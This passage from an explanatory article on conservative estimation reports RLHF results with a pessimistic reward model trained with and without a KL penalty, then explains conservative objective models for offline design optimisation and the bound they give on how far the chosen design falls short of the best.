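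*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model itself to be pessimistic, then trains language models against it with PPO, a standard algorithm. The table shows how often these models' answers beat human-written ones.

| Training on the pessimistic reward | Win rate against human answers | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| with a KL penalty | 36.0% | 11.6 |
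| without a KL penalty | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Removing the KL penalty made the policy much worse with an ordinary reward model but improved it with the pessimistic one, even though the policy moved about ten times as far from the reference model. This fits the two conditions, because once the reward no longer overvalues the policy, a KL penalty mostly undervalues good policies that are far from the reference model. The evidence is limited, though. The gain is 4.8 percentage points for one training algorithm, and both policies still lost to the human answers more often than they won. A win rate also doesn't show that the reward model's scores were below the true ones.

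### Designing objects from past experiments

The two conditions also apply where there are no policies. In offline design optimisation, engineers use records of tested designs, such as proteins or materials, to look for a better one without running new experiments. They fit a model that predicts performance and search for the design with the highest prediction. That prediction may be high only because the model is wrong.

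*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to reduce a model's overestimates of how well untested designs will perform. During training, the method repeatedly searches for designs with high predictions, then lowers those predictions relative to the ones for tested designs. This lowers predictions most for the designs that the search would otherwise favor. A tuning parameter controls how far the predictions fall, and if it is too small, some may stay above the true values.

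If the cautious predictions never exceed the true values, the design the engineers choose is worse than the best design by at most the amount the model underestimates the best design. The same bound holds for the penalised scores in the one-step example.

This argument needs only the general inequality for proxies. Design problems do not involve visit frequencies, transition probabilities or errors that grow with the horizon, which are specific to sequential problems. They also need no baseline, because measured performance has an absolute scale. But engineers usually want a design better than any they have tested, whereas an expert's demonstrations already contain near-optimal behaviour. In design problems, it may therefore be harder to predict a good option's performance accurately than to avoid overvaluing a bad one.
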